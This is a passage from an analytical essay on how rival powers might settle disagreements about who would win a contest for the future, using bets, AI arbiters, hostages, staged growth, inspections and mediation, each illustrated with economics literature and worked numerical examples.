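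Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, suggest a stricter test, under which everyone must gain according to each party's beliefs. The bet on strength passes when it replaces the contest. Red estimates that Blue has a 20% chance of being stronger, which makes the bet worth 20 to Blue and the contest only 10. The joint AI fails because Red thinks Blue has only a 5% chance of being vindicated. To sign that deal, each party would have to believe that the other was making a mistake by signing.

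### When settling the bet is dangerous

Building a superintelligence to settle a moral disagreement could be far more destructive than cutting open a pillow. Michael Dickens replied to OscarD that if the two powers are willing to cooperate, they should agree not to build one until there is broad consensus on how to do it safely.

Suppose Red thinks the joint AI has a 5% chance of destroying everything and Blue thinks the chance is 25%. Each is so confident that the AI will otherwise rule in their favor that Red values the project at about 90 and Blue at about 71. Both prefer it to an equal split that doesn't require building the AI, which would be worth 50 to each. Yet the split has a combined value of 100, while the project's is 95 under Red's belief and 75 under Blue's. They accept a danger that neither belief justifies because each expects to win the verdict.

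If the only alternative is the contest, with its combined value of 80, the project is better under Red's belief and worse under Blue's, so the belief-neutral test does not rank the two. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that the test leaves some options unranked, and they advise a planner not to intervene in these cases.

### Wanting to win or wanting to be right

The discussion so far has assumed that each power wants the AI to endorse its own values. Opposite predictions matter much less if both want the correct values to prevail, whatever those are. Suppose both think that one of their two views is correct and that the AI has a 90% chance of finding out which. If each values a future run entirely on the correct view at 100 and one run entirely on the wrong view at 0, both value the joint AI at 90 and an equal split at 50, since the split gives half of the resources to the wrong view.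 The powers still disagree about what the AI will conclude, but they want the joint AI for the same reason, and the deal passes all three tests even when the alternative is an equal split.

A power could test its own motives by imagining that the AI ruled against it. If it would treat the ruling as proof that the training went wrong, it wants its own values to win.

Reflection might also lead to a conclusion that neither side expects and both would like. Gilboa and colleagues describe Abigail and Bart, who each have 2 units of income and can invest them in a joint project. The project returns 3 to Abigail and nothing to Bart in the first state, the reverse in the second, and 4 to each in the third. Abigail is certain of the first state and Bart of the second. Their investment passes the no-betting test because both would still expect to gain if they agreed, for instance, that all three states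 were equally likely. Brunnermeier and colleagues' basic test excludes this belief because it considers only averages of Abigail's and Bart's beliefs, all of which give the third state no chance.

Gilboa and colleagues argue that when two people disagree, at least one is wrong, so both may be. Mongin shows that an observer can even have good reason to reject a prediction that both people share. Suppose two people each secretly draw a ball from an urn in which one ball in ten is white, and both tell the observer that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Only someone who had drawn a white ball would think this, so the observer can infer that both balls are white and the number is even. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) studies a planner who worries that the individuals' beliefs are misspecified.

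This makes it hard to dismiss a good third outcome just because neither power expects it. But it also makes the no-betting test easy to pass, since someone can usually imagine a conclusion that would please everybody.

### Whose judgment should count?

According to finm, the basic case for early deals is that all parties improve their prospects, as they each judge them, and nobody else is hurt. If that is enough, it does not matter that Red and Blue expect opposite verdicts. A philosophical version of this argument takes Savage's theory of choice to mean that a difference in beliefs deserves the same respect as a difference in taste, such as one person preferring apples and another bananas.

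Gilboa and colleagues call this view coherent but do not accept it, because people consult experts about probabilities and change their minds when they see evidence, while nobody needs an expert to tell them which fruit they like. Gilboa and colleagues also admit that their no-betting test is pointless if probabilities are objective quantities that all rational people can measure, since there would then be no lasting disagreement. The probability that a superintelligence would reach a particular conclusion about ethics is far from measurable, and a government may not have a precise figure for it. In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the test might be too narrow for people who lack precise probabilities.

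Brunnermeier and colleagues concede that their test is paternalistic. They limit it to cases where the planner has evidence of distorted beliefs, such as a psychological bias. The experiments with the motorcyclist's lawsuit provide such evidence, because people read the same file differently after learning which side they were on. Two civilizations with different priors might disagree without any such distortion, which would make the case for overruling them weaker.

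Deferring to people's judgment about a bet is easier to defend when they gamble with their own money. The leaders of Red and Blue would be betting the futures of people who never agreed to the bet, including everyone born later on the losing side. This is a good reason for finm's proposed cap on the fraction of future resources that anyone can stake. Finm also proposes voiding deals that were clearly misconceived when they were made. A court applying this rule would have to ignore the outcome, since one side is bound to be wrong when the two make opposite predictions.

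Avoiding a contest saves resources no matter who is right, which makes it a better argument for such deals than deference. OscarD also expects a joint project to reduce racing and leave more time for safety work. He worries that two powers that only divided space might later threaten each other, fight, or waste resources competing. If that rivalry used up a tenth of everything, an equal split would be worth 45 to each power. A safe joint AI would be worth 50 to each at even odds, so it would pass the no-betting test against the split as well.

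### Agreements that last until the first ruling

If both sides sign a deal because each expects to be proved right, the deal becomes less attractive to one of them as the results come in. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models a related problem, in which two parties can join an agreement whose system for settling disputes favors one of them, but neither knows which. Either can leave at any time without penalty.

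In the simplest version, the agreement gives the favored party an average of *v* per year and the other party nothing, while each would get *s* per year outside it. A party that gives itself a probability *p* of being favored stays as long as *pv* is at least *s*. If *v* is four times *s*, each party must give itself at least a 25% chance of being favored to stay. Once the first ruling shows which party the system favors, the other party leaves.

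If one party, when favored, would win rulings more often than the other would when favored, a long period without rulings is evidence that it isn't favored, and it may leave before losing a single case. Every agreement in the model eventually ends, so when outsiders benefit enough from the agreement, the best design makes rulings as rare as possible without discouraging the parties from joining.

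The two parties in this model share a prior, so their estimates of their own chances of being favored always add up to 100%. Mutual optimism could also sustain agreements that leave the parties worse off in total. Suppose an agreement gives the favored party 100 and the other nothing, while each would get 60 outside it. Parties that agreed on the odds would never both join, because each would need at least a 60% chance of being favored. Two parties that each put their own chance at 80% would both join, giving up a combined 120 for 100. Bowen and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the agreement produces more in total than the parties would get outside it.

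The paper illustrates the model with the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization, set up in 1995 to make final rulings on trade disputes. Its rules were vague about when countries could use special protective tariffs. The United States complained of "judicial overreach" and disabled the body in 2019, after a series of rulings against its use of these tariffs. In January 2023, the United States also lost a major dispute about cars under its new trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, an agreement it had hailed as a win. These cases show how vague terms can let each side expect favorable rulings, though a government may have other reasons for abandoning a court.

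In a reply to finm, Owen Cotton-Barratt asks whether parties could agree only on general principles of exchange and trust wiser people in the future to interpret them fairly. If Red and Blue did this, the same problem could arise, because each side could sign while expecting the interpretation it prefers.

One side could have a reason to withdraw even before the joint AI was finished. Suppose the AI reports its moral conclusions one at a time, and each of the first four is twice as likely if it will eventually endorse Blue's values as if it will endorse Red's. Red's confidence that the AI will endorse its values would fall from 95% to about 70% after three reports and 54% after four. If the contest were still worth 70 to Red, Red would have a reason to withdraw after the fourth report, when Blue would be almost certain of success.

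Keeping the conclusions secret would delay this, but each power could train a smaller model on the same texts and check its conclusions. OscarD thinks a joint superintelligence would solve the enforcement problem. It could do so only once it was powerful enough to stop either side from leaving.

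## How could a bet about the future be settled and paid?

A contingent split has to depend on an event that both parties can observe. If Red and Blue divide the future peacefully, nobody will see which of them would have won the contest, so they have to bet on a stand-in for that outcome.

The economist Schelling (1980) explains in *The Strategy of Conflict* that the same difficulty comes up in ordinary bargains. Someone who buys a vote in a secret election cannot see how the voter votes, so he may have to make the payment depend on whether his candidate wins.

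### How close must the event be to the contest?

Suppose a test has a probability *r* of favoring the party that would have won the contest. A party that puts its chance of winning the contest at *p* will put its chance of winning the test at *pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). If *p* is 95% and *r* is 80%, that comes to 77%.

For two linear parties this confident, even a bet that gives everything to the winner of the test is therefore worth only 77% of the whole. If each would lose 10% by fighting, a fight is worth 85%, so they will refuse the bet unless the test is right at least 89% of the time. Two equally confident logarithmic parties dividing 10,000 units would need a test that is right about 86% of the time. A party that is nearly sure of winning a fight sees an unreliable test mainly as a risk of losing what it would otherwise have won.

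A bet could be settled by a measured lead, such as which party has more computing power on a set date. The terms of such a bet need careful wording even when the bettors cannot influence the figure. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a wager in which the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because the comparison is with a previous peak, a rebound from a recession does not count. Only humans count toward the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the government's third estimate.

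None of these five people can do much to change American output, but Red and Blue would be betting on figures they produce themselves. Suppose each party's chance of leading on the set date equals its share of what the two spend on leading. The bet would then restart the race, and two linear parties would each spend a quarter of the gap between the winner's share and the loser's. If the winner gets 80% and the loser 20%, each would spend 15% of the whole, more than the 10% each would have lost by fighting. An earlier date would leave less time for this spending, but the result would also be weaker evidence of who would have prevailed decades later.

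Someone can also tamper with the record. In November 2025, gamblers on the website Polymarket bet on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month. According to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, the map that Polymarket relied on showed a false Russian advance just as the bet was being settled. The edit disappeared before the next day's updates, but NV's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* (2025) reports that those who had backed Russia had already won the bet. The Institute for the Study of War, which publishes the map, now marks when each day's changes are final, according to its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology*.

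A trial of strength over a small part of the stakes would be harder to fake. Red and Blue might compete for a single asteroid, or let their AI systems attack copies of each other's defenses. But a weapon that depends on surprise may work only once, so a party counting on one would have to reveal it in the trial or risk losing the bet. Both parties would also train for the trial, and a small fight could grow into the full contest.

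An arbiter could judge who would have won by weighing evidence that no single measurement or trial covers. Each party would then try to impress the arbiter with its strength, and the most reliable way to do that is to gain more of it.

A random draw, like the lotteries Fearon suggests for prizes that cannot be divided, avoids all these problems because neither party can influence it. But its result does not depend on strength, so two parties that each expect to win the contest cannot use it to bet on their disagreement. Events that more closely resemble the contest work better as bets, but they also reward both sides more for preparing to fight.

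### An AI model as arbiter

Small bets can rely on personal trust. Caplan is an economist who doubts that AI will do anything dramatic soon. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he agrees to pay Karnofsky $5,000 if any of several conditions, including one about world output, is plausibly true in some year through 2044. Caplan himself will decide what is plausible. In the growth bet, the bettors will choose a neutral third party later to settle any disputes. That also takes goodwill, because by then each side may know which candidates would rule against it.

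For larger deals, Forethought proposes an AI model as the arbiter. In its example, Ava and Ben choose a model, possibly one that does not exist yet, from a developer they both roughly trust. They agree on the date of the ruling, the exact wording of the question, and tests of fairness, openness and rigor that the model must pass. On that date, the model reviews what people have learned about the question and reasons about it at length. It then rules for Ava or Ben, or for neither, which voids the deal.

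Ava and Ben could use this method for moral questions, such as whether moral realism is correct. Without an AI arbiter, they would need a wise friend whose conclusion they would both accept. Forethought suggests that a model could be more impartial because it would have no personal ties to either of them and could already have a reputation for answering similar questions fairly. Its biases might also be easier to audit.

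Forethought concedes that the parties would have to negotiate which model and prompt to use. For great powers, this could be as hard as the original negotiation. Neither China nor the United States would have much reason to trust the other's model about the merits of liberalism. Agreeing to use a future model could be worse, because the power that led in AI at the time would be best placed to shape it.

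People can check a model's forecasts against events, but they have no set of known correct answers for moral questions. They could test whether a ruling stays the same when they reword the question or swap the parties' names. This would catch some kinds of bias, but a model could pass and still be consistently wrong.

A ruling for neither side would also be more dangerous between great powers. Ava and Ben would keep what they had, but Red and Blue would return to the contest, perhaps after one of them had gained a long lead. Red and Blue would therefore need to agree beforehand on a fixed split in case the ruling favored neither. If the deal also let the model cancel terms that were misconceived from the start, the losing party would always have a reason to ask it to do so.

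### Why the parties might ignore the result

A ruling is useful only if it binds both sides. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) compares the problem to a contract dispute, where arbitration saves nothing if the loser can still go to court or refuse to comply.

Red and Blue could each have a reason not to honor the bet. Suppose both are linear, each is 95% sure of winning the contest, and the test is right 90% of the time. If Red loses the test, it will still give itself a 68% chance of winning the contest. Fighting would then be worth 58% of the whole to Red after costs, while honoring a winner-take-all bet would be worth nothing.

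With logarithmic values, the winner of the test is more likely to break the agreement. The best bet on this test would give the winner 8,600 of the 10,000 units. After winning, Red would be more than 99% sure that it could win the contest too, so the contest would be worth about 9,480 units to it.

Bettors who distrust each other can put their stakes in escrow, where a third party holds them until the result is known. But as Forethought points out, escrow cannot hold wealth that nobody has yet. In its example of the United States and China, each country controls 10 units today. If both put everything they now own in escrow, the escrow would cover only 0.2% of the 10,000 units they are dividing.

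### If stars are sold, handed out or not for sale

Private deals have the advantage of courts, but Forethought thinks their prospects depend on how people come to own new resources such as stars.

Two people could bet by putting money they already have in escrow, and the winner could spend it when a government auctions the stars. If the auction is fair, someone with twice as many dollars can buy twice as many stars. Radio frequency auctions are a precedent. People treated the first serious proposal for one as a joke, but the first such auction in the United States raised more than $600 million. The bet still requires the escrow service to survive and the money to keep its value until the auction.

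A government might instead give every citizen an equal number of tradeable certificates for stars. If these certificates became most of the wealth in the economy, today's savings would be too small for a large bet. People would have to stake certificates they had not yet received, and most common-law courts would not enforce such a bet. In general, people cannot sign away income from a contract that does not exist yet. Even when the income is guaranteed, the law often restricts such deals to protect people from themselves.

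If nobody can buy or sell the new resources, people could still trade influence over how others use them. Most democracies ban the sale of votes, but US voters can effectively swap them, and legislators routinely do. Forethought knows of no precedent for a swap that depends on an uncertain outcome, but guesses the law would allow one. Two people could also agree on how each would spend money on politics.

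In each case, a government has to run the auction, hand out the certificates or administer the resources. Great powers have no government above them, and whichever power prevailed could change the auction's rules or cancel the certificates.

### Paying before the outcome

An advance payment can help when one party could not otherwise collect. Caplan (2017) published the terms of his bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears that AI will destroy the world. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start, since nobody would be left to pay Yudkowsky if he turned out to be right. Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that is not aligned with human aims has ended the world before January 1, 2030. Under the terms, the world has ended only if no biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth.

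Doubling the money in 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year, so Caplan considers this mainly a bet that interest rates after inflation will stay below that. If Yudkowsky could borrow at 2% after inflation, the terms would favor him only if he thought there was more than about a 35% chance that he would not have to repay. However, these terms are weak evidence of what he believes, because he said in the comments that he had lost two bets in 2016 and wanted, half in jest, to exploit Caplan's record of winning.

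*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second bet with the same deadline, in which Caplan paid Greg Colburn $250 for a promise of $500, adjusted for inflation. With less than four years left, that is a return of at least about 19% a year.

Paying first protects only the person who receives the advance. Caplan still has to collect in 2030, and one of his readers pointed out that he should allow for the risk that Yudkowsky will not pay. This risk is tolerable because Yudkowsky will still have a reputation to protect if the world survives.

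Suppose Blue paid Red now in return for a promised share of the future if Red prevailed. Red would keep the payment even if Blue prevailed. But if Red prevailed, Blue could not make it hand over the share. A Blue that was optimistic about its own chances would also pay little for a promise that mattered only if Red prevailed.

A payment in computer chips or territory would make matters worse by helping Red prevail. Things a party values for their own sake are a safer form of payment. If Tomasik's animal welfarists received reforms that spare animals from suffering today, they would keep that benefit even if the deep ecologists later took control of everything else.

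### Deposits and hostages

A deposit gives the party who holds it a reason to cheat. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman imagines a buyer who agrees to pay $10 a bushel for rice that the seller will deliver in a month. If the buyer pays a deposit, the seller can keep it and sell the rice to someone else, and if the seller pays one, the buyer can keep it and refuse delivery.

A hostage avoids this problem because it is valuable only to the party who gives it. If the buyer hands over his eldest son, the seller gains nothing by keeping the boy, but the buyer has a strong reason to honor the contract.

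Commercial commitments can work similarly. Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) associates them mainly with specialized, irreversible investments. For example, a factory that can supply only one customer loses most of its value if the deal collapses. Schelling mentions partners who tear a treasure map in half, or let one carry the gun and the other the ammunition. Red and Blue could make their industries depend on each other's parts, but this would protect the deal only until one of them learned to make the missing parts.

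A hostage is useless if the giver does not care enough about it or if the holder will not harm it. Friedman gives an example from a 12th-century English civil war. John Marshal gave King Stephen his second son to guarantee that he would surrender a castle if no help arrived within three days. Marshal used the time to bring in troops and supplies, then told Stephen that he could make more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to kill the boy.

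Great powers already hold each other's populations hostage. Schelling argues that two countries that leave their people undefended against nuclear attack are in the same position as if they had exchanged hostages. The arrangement is stable only if neither can destroy the other's ability to strike back. Forethought gives the example of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defenses to keep both sides vulnerable.

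Such hostages could protect a division of the future only while both sides remain vulnerable. Once one power could disable the other's weapons, it could take everything without fear of retaliation.

### Growing in step

Schelling also suggests dividing a promise into small parts. If two people each agree to give the Red Cross a million dollars if the other does too, each may be tempted to let the other pay first and then keep his own money. If they take turns making small contributions, neither ever risks more than one contribution.

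Forethought applies the same idea to great powers, which could expand at matching rates and retaliate against small violations. This requires that each can see what the other is doing, that no single violation can be decisive, and that both care enough about future cooperation. (The next section discusses how well rivals can measure each other's capabilities.)

A sudden change in power is dangerous even without secrets or mutual optimism. Powell shows that a party about to become much stronger cannot credibly promise to remain generous. Suppose Red and Blue divide a yearly output of 1 and value next year's output at 90% of this year's. All present and future output is then worth 10, and fighting would destroy a tenth of it, leaving 9. Red has a 70% chance of winning a war now, so attacking is worth 6.3 to it.

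Suppose Blue's chance of winning will rise from 30% to 60% by next year. Blue will then be able to get 5.4 by fighting, so it cannot credibly promise to leave Red more than 4.6. Even if Blue also gives Red all of this year's output, the offer is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 4.6, or about 5.1, which is less than Red expects from attacking now, so Red attacks. If Blue's chance will rise only to 40%, Blue can offer up to about 6.8, which is enough for a deal.

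If Blue instead rose to 60% in 12 equal monthly steps, and the two renegotiated after each, no step would be large enough to make Red attack. Red would attack if Blue gained more than about 11 percentage points in the first month. Growing in step could therefore work between great powers if technology advances gradually, but it is a poor safeguard against a breakthrough that one side can develop in secret and use within weeks.

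### A jointly held enforcer

The powers would need an enforcer stronger than either of them to bind a party that could already win. Forethought suggests they could jointly create a military force controlled by AI systems bound to uphold the deal. In the past, any such force would itself have become the most valuable thing for either side to capture. But Forethought thinks AI systems designed by both sides might resist tampering and have motives that each side could verify.

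A less ambitious version would leave each power with its own enforcement system. Each could hand some decisions to AI systems that would retaliate against violations, even when retaliation no longer served any purpose. Unlike King Stephen, such a system would not hesitate, and it could match its response to the size of the violation. Each power could also install systems that would damage its own side if that side broke the deal. But Blue would have to verify that Red's system would act against Red and that Red could not switch it off.

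Of these arrangements, only a joint force could reliably protect the weaker side after the balance of power collapsed. The powers would have to finish setting it up before either gained a decisive lead. Forethought is unsure that such a deal could be enforced but is more hopeful than not, partly because the powers could combine several methods.

Forethought also notes that a deal can be worth making even if it might fail. Red and Blue would lose little by trying if failure only returned them to the contest they would have had anyway. But if Red had slowed its program or revealed its secrets in the meantime, failure could leave it worse off than if it had never signed.

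### Limits on what anyone can stake

Parties have less reason to cheat when less is at stake, which is another argument for capping the stakes. Forethought suggests that a cap could limit how much anyone can own or how much of their own claim people can trade away, and gives the example of 10% of each person's eventual claim.

A bet capped this low would do little for two rivals who each expect to win. Suppose Red and Blue start from an equal split and each stakes a tenth of its half, so that the winner gets 55% and the loser 45%. If they have linear values and each is 70% sure of winning, the deal is worth 52% to each. If fighting would reduce each side's expected share by 10 percentage points, each needs a deal worth at least 60%.

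Two powers with logarithmic utility would gain almost nothing from such a bet. Both already prefer an equal fixed split to the contest as long as each puts its own chance of winning at no more than about 92.5%, and the capped bet raises that limit only to about 93.4%. At 95%, each would have to stake about 30% of its half for both to prefer the deal.

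## Can verifying each side's capabilities close the gap?

Bets and deposits leave Red and Blue as optimistic as before. If each side is optimistic because of capabilities it keeps secret, they could try to remove the disagreement by showing each other what they have. Inspections are more informative than claims of strength, because a weak party can claim to be strong but can't show an inspector missiles it doesn't have.

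### Why silence looks like weakness

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that people who can prove good news about themselves at no cost often cannot keep bad news secret. Economists call this result full unraveling, and *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) summarizes it.

Suppose Blue's chance of beating Red is 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 70%, and Red considers all five equally likely. Blue can prove its chance without losing anything by doing so, and its share in a deal will equal Red's estimate of that chance. If Blue stayed silent whatever its strength, Red's estimate would be 50%, so a Blue with a 60% or 70% chance does better by proving it. Red then infers that a silent Blue has a chance of 30%, 40% or 50%, which averages 40%, so a Blue with a 50% chance also proves it. Red's estimate for a silent Blue falls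 to 35%, and a Blue with a 40% chance proves it too. Only a Blue with a 30% chance has no reason to prove it, and Red can infer that chance from its silence, so the two sides agree on the odds in every case.

This works only if Red knows that Blue could have proved its strength. Suppose there is an even chance that Blue has no means of proof, perhaps because nobody has tested its best weapon. Red then estimates a silent Blue's chance of winning at about 46%, so a Blue with a 30% or 40% chance can stay silent and seem stronger than it is. If Blue would lose 10% of the resources by fighting, a Blue that has a 60% or 70% chance but cannot prove it would still rather fight than accept 46%.

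Blue must also gain something by convincing Red. In Slantchev and Tarar's model, Red makes a single final offer. With the numbers used earlier, a strong Blue has a 70% chance of winning, a weak one has 30%, and each side loses 10% of what is at stake by fighting. If a strong Blue proves its strength, Red offers it 60%, which is what Blue could expect from fighting, so Blue gains nothing from the proof. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies this kind of situation, in which the informed side does no better when the other side knows everything.

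The informed side may then prefer to prove only part of the truth. Suppose Blue's forces could have any of ten equally likely configurations, of which the first four are strong and the other six weak. If Red learns nothing, it makes the low offer of 20%, and a strong Blue fights. But suppose that whenever Blue has one of the first six configurations, it proves only that it has one of those six. Red then sees a two-thirds chance that Blue is strong, just enough to make the safe offer of 60% worthwhile. If Blue has one of the last four, it cannot offer this proof and accepts 20%. Nobody fights, although Red never learns exactly how strong Blue is.

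The paper proves that, under its assumptions, voluntary disclosure can achieve virtually everything the informed side could achieve by committing in advance to a rule about what to reveal. But it warns that having evidence can make that side worse off. If Red thinks there is a 70% chance that Blue is strong and Blue can prove nothing, Red offers Blue 60% whether Blue is strong or weak. If Blue can prove its strength and Red treats silence as weakness, a strong Blue still gets 60%, but a weak one gets only 20%.

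### When an inspection shows too much

A party with little to gain from proving its strength may refuse if the proof carries even a small risk. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, Blue has a weak point in one of two places, and an inspection of its army would reveal which. Red would lose more by striking the wrong place than it would gain by striking the right one, so it would not attack unless an inspection had shown it where to strike. If a strong Blue would lose even 5% of the resources in that attack, it will refuse the inspection and, if Red then makes the low offer, fight. If proving its strength would instead raise Blue's expected share from 60% to 70%, Blue would accept a loss of up to 10% of the resources.

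Some capabilities lose their value when a rival learns about them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) mentions research on states that hide their military strength, even at the risk of war, because a rival that knew about it would take effective countermeasures.

Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons. Arming is wasteful in the same way as war, since both sides would be better off if they spent less and kept the same balance of power. They propose that a deal requires monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather use what it learns to attack or build up its own forces. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain the lack of agreements, because a state can let its rival inspect whatever the rival wants.

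Their model can put numbers on both requirements. Suppose all present and future output is worth 10 and a war would destroy 1 of it. Red can expect 6 from a war now, and Blue can expect 3. If Blue spends a year working on a secret weapon, at a cost of 0.1, it has a probability *λ* of succeeding, after which it could expect 7. An agreement not to build the weapon saves the 1 that a war would destroy, and Red can promise this to Blue as a reward. Blue loses the reward if it gets the weapon, or if it fails but Red detects the attempt, which Red does with probability *τ*. If next year's output is worth 90% of this year's, Blue will keep the agreement when

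0.9[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] ≥ 0.9*λ*(7 − 3) − 0.1

The left side is the reward Blue can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. If the attempt has a 20% chance of success, Red must have at least a 61% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 15%, a detection rate of about 40% is enough.

Red may be able to detect this much with satellites and spies. If not, Blue has to admit inspectors, and the second requirement applies. With a 20% chance of success, no agreement works if what the inspectors learn raises the value of war for Red from 6 to more than about 6.3. That is equivalent to raising Red's chance of winning by only about 3.5 percentage points.

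If inspections gave Red no military advantage at all, the model implies that the two could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, Red would notice a violation at once and respond just as it would have without an agreement, so signing would cost it nothing. (This assumes that Blue can make only modest progress before Red has time to react.)

The table summarizes the main cases that Coe and Vaynman use to test the theory.

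| Weapons to limit | Could rivals check from outside? | What inspections could expose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships between the world wars | Yes, through spies and the press | No inspections needed | Treaties without inspections |
| Air and land forces between the world wars | No, because civilian planes and conscripts could quickly serve in a war | Shortages in British defenses | No agreement |
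| US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | No, because the launchers were mobile | Secrets about other weapons | No agreement |
| The same missiles, 1985–87 | No | Much less, under narrower inspections | Treaty with inspections |
| Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, 1990–2003 | No | Saddam Hussein's personal security | No deal, then an invasion |

Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors to hide Saddam's vulnerability to a coup. The office responsible for hiding the programs also protected Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Many American officials followed the unraveling argument and mistakenly took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

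Britain had a different reason to refuse inspections in the 1930s. Its navy minister feared that they would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard", which would give France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This figure does not measure how much of that spending inspections could have prevented. Officials who oppose an agreement for other reasons can also claim that inspections would endanger security. In the 1980s, Soviet political leaders concluded that their military was resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country's strength.

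### Disclosure in return for a commitment

A strong Blue with a weak point would have no reason to refuse inspectors if Red could bind itself not to attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton imagine each party choosing a commitment device that determines what it will reveal and do, depending on the other party's device. If both choose suitable devices, they disclose their secrets and carry out an agreed plan. If Blue chooses a different device, Red tells Blue nothing and punishes it.

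DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any outcome the parties could jointly produce, as long as each party expects to get at least as much as it could while being punished. This includes outcomes that waste nothing, even where unconditional disclosure would fail.

Verification also removes an obstacle that Fey and Ramsay identified for procedures in which parties can only make claims about their strength. Because disclosure would reveal Blue's actual strength, a weak Blue can no longer collect a strong Blue's share, and the parties can make Blue's share depend on its strength.

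The theorem assumes that the parties have a common prior and can see exactly what each other's devices will do. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest using computer programs that read each other's code. Each program would cooperate only if the other would disclose its information and cooperate too. To stop the programs from checking each other forever, each would have a small chance of cooperating unconditionally. A rival could exploit this, but if the chance is 1%, the rival could gain at most about 2% of the game's largest payoff.

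A program's code might contain the secret, so two AI systems could put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies could read each other, but their only output would be the decisions and information that both sides had agreed to disclose. If either copy tried to send out anything more, the box would delete its contents.

DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no current institution or AI system has the transparency and the ability to commit that this requires. Governments are especially far from it, since they have no code that others could read to see whether they will attack. If Red could credibly promise never to exploit what it learned, it could probably also credibly promise to honor a division of the future, which is the promise great powers find hardest to make.

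### A mediator who keeps secrets

Another option is for each side to tell the truth only to a mediator, who then decides what to pass on. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies a mediator who cannot enforce anything, has no money to offer and knows less than the parties do.

In a simple version of the model, Red and Blue are each equally likely to be strong or weak. A war destroys 30% of the resources. A strong party takes all the rest from a weak one, while equally strong parties split it equally. A strong party can therefore expect 52.5% of the original resources from a war against an unknown rival, so it will refuse an equal split unless it learns that the rival is also strong.

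Each party privately tells the mediator how strong it is. The best mediator responds as follows:

- If both say they are weak, she proposes an equal split.
- If only one says it is strong, she proposes 70% for that party with a probability of 62.5%, and an equal split otherwise.
- If both say they are strong, she proposes an equal split half the time. The other half of the time she withdraws, and they fight.

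A strong party that receives an equal offer cannot tell whether its rival is strong or weak. It puts the chance of a weak rival at about 43%, which makes a war worth exactly 50% to it, the same as the offer, so it has no reason to refuse. A weak party has no reason to claim to be strong, because if its rival is strong, the claim may start a war that the weak party would lose.

Under these rules, war breaks out 12.5% of the time. If the parties told each other their strength directly and truthfully, the best comparable arrangement would lead to war 20% of the time. A weak party risks less by admitting its weakness when its rival may never hear of it, so the mediator needs fewer wars to discourage lying. Hörner and colleagues prove that even an arbitrator who could enforce her decisions would do no better.

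The mediator must keep what she hears confidential and withdraw when the rules require it. If she always looked for a peaceful solution, a weak party could safely claim to be strong. Hörner and colleagues concede that mediation may have no advantage over direct talks if she cannot commit to withdrawing. She would find that commitment very hard to keep if withdrawal meant a war for control of the future.

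Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested this method by letting people negotiate either directly or through a computer that followed the best mediator's published rules. People were more honest with the computer, but they reached peaceful settlements no more often. One reason is that, in theory, a strong party expects to do exactly as well by accepting an equal split as by fighting. If even a few weak parties claim to be strong, an equal offer is more likely to come from a weak rival, so the strong party does better to fight.

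### Proving one fact at a time

Inspectors can sometimes check a single fact without seeing anything else. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over intermediate-range missiles, the Americans devised a sensor for the exit of a missile factory. It would show whether a departing missile was the banned type but reveal no technical details of the other missiles made there. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the inspections revealed enough to make an agreement possible and exposed far less than the "anytime anywhere" inspections the United States had first proposed.

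Verifying a nuclear warhead raises the same difficulty, because an inspector has to confirm that the object is genuine without learning its design. In principle, an instrument can compare the object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine and display only whether the two match.

Such methods work best for checking whether a party has complied with an agreement. To bargain over the future, Red and Blue need to know who would win a contest, which they can't learn by inspecting any single object. But a limited proof can help. If two linear parties each give themselves a 70% chance of winning, and each would lose the equivalent of 10% of the future by fighting, their estimates need to fall from a total of 140% to 120% before a division can be acceptable to both. Red might achieve this by proving that it has at least a certain number of working weapons, without revealing where they are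 or how they work. Red would have to choose a fact that Blue also thought important.

A third party could instead inspect everything and report only whether each side had complied. Coe and Vaynman think this would avoid the problem in principle. In practice, each state may fear that the inspectors favor its rival or that the rival has spies among them, as Iraq had reason to fear.

### Could inspectors measure AI capabilities?

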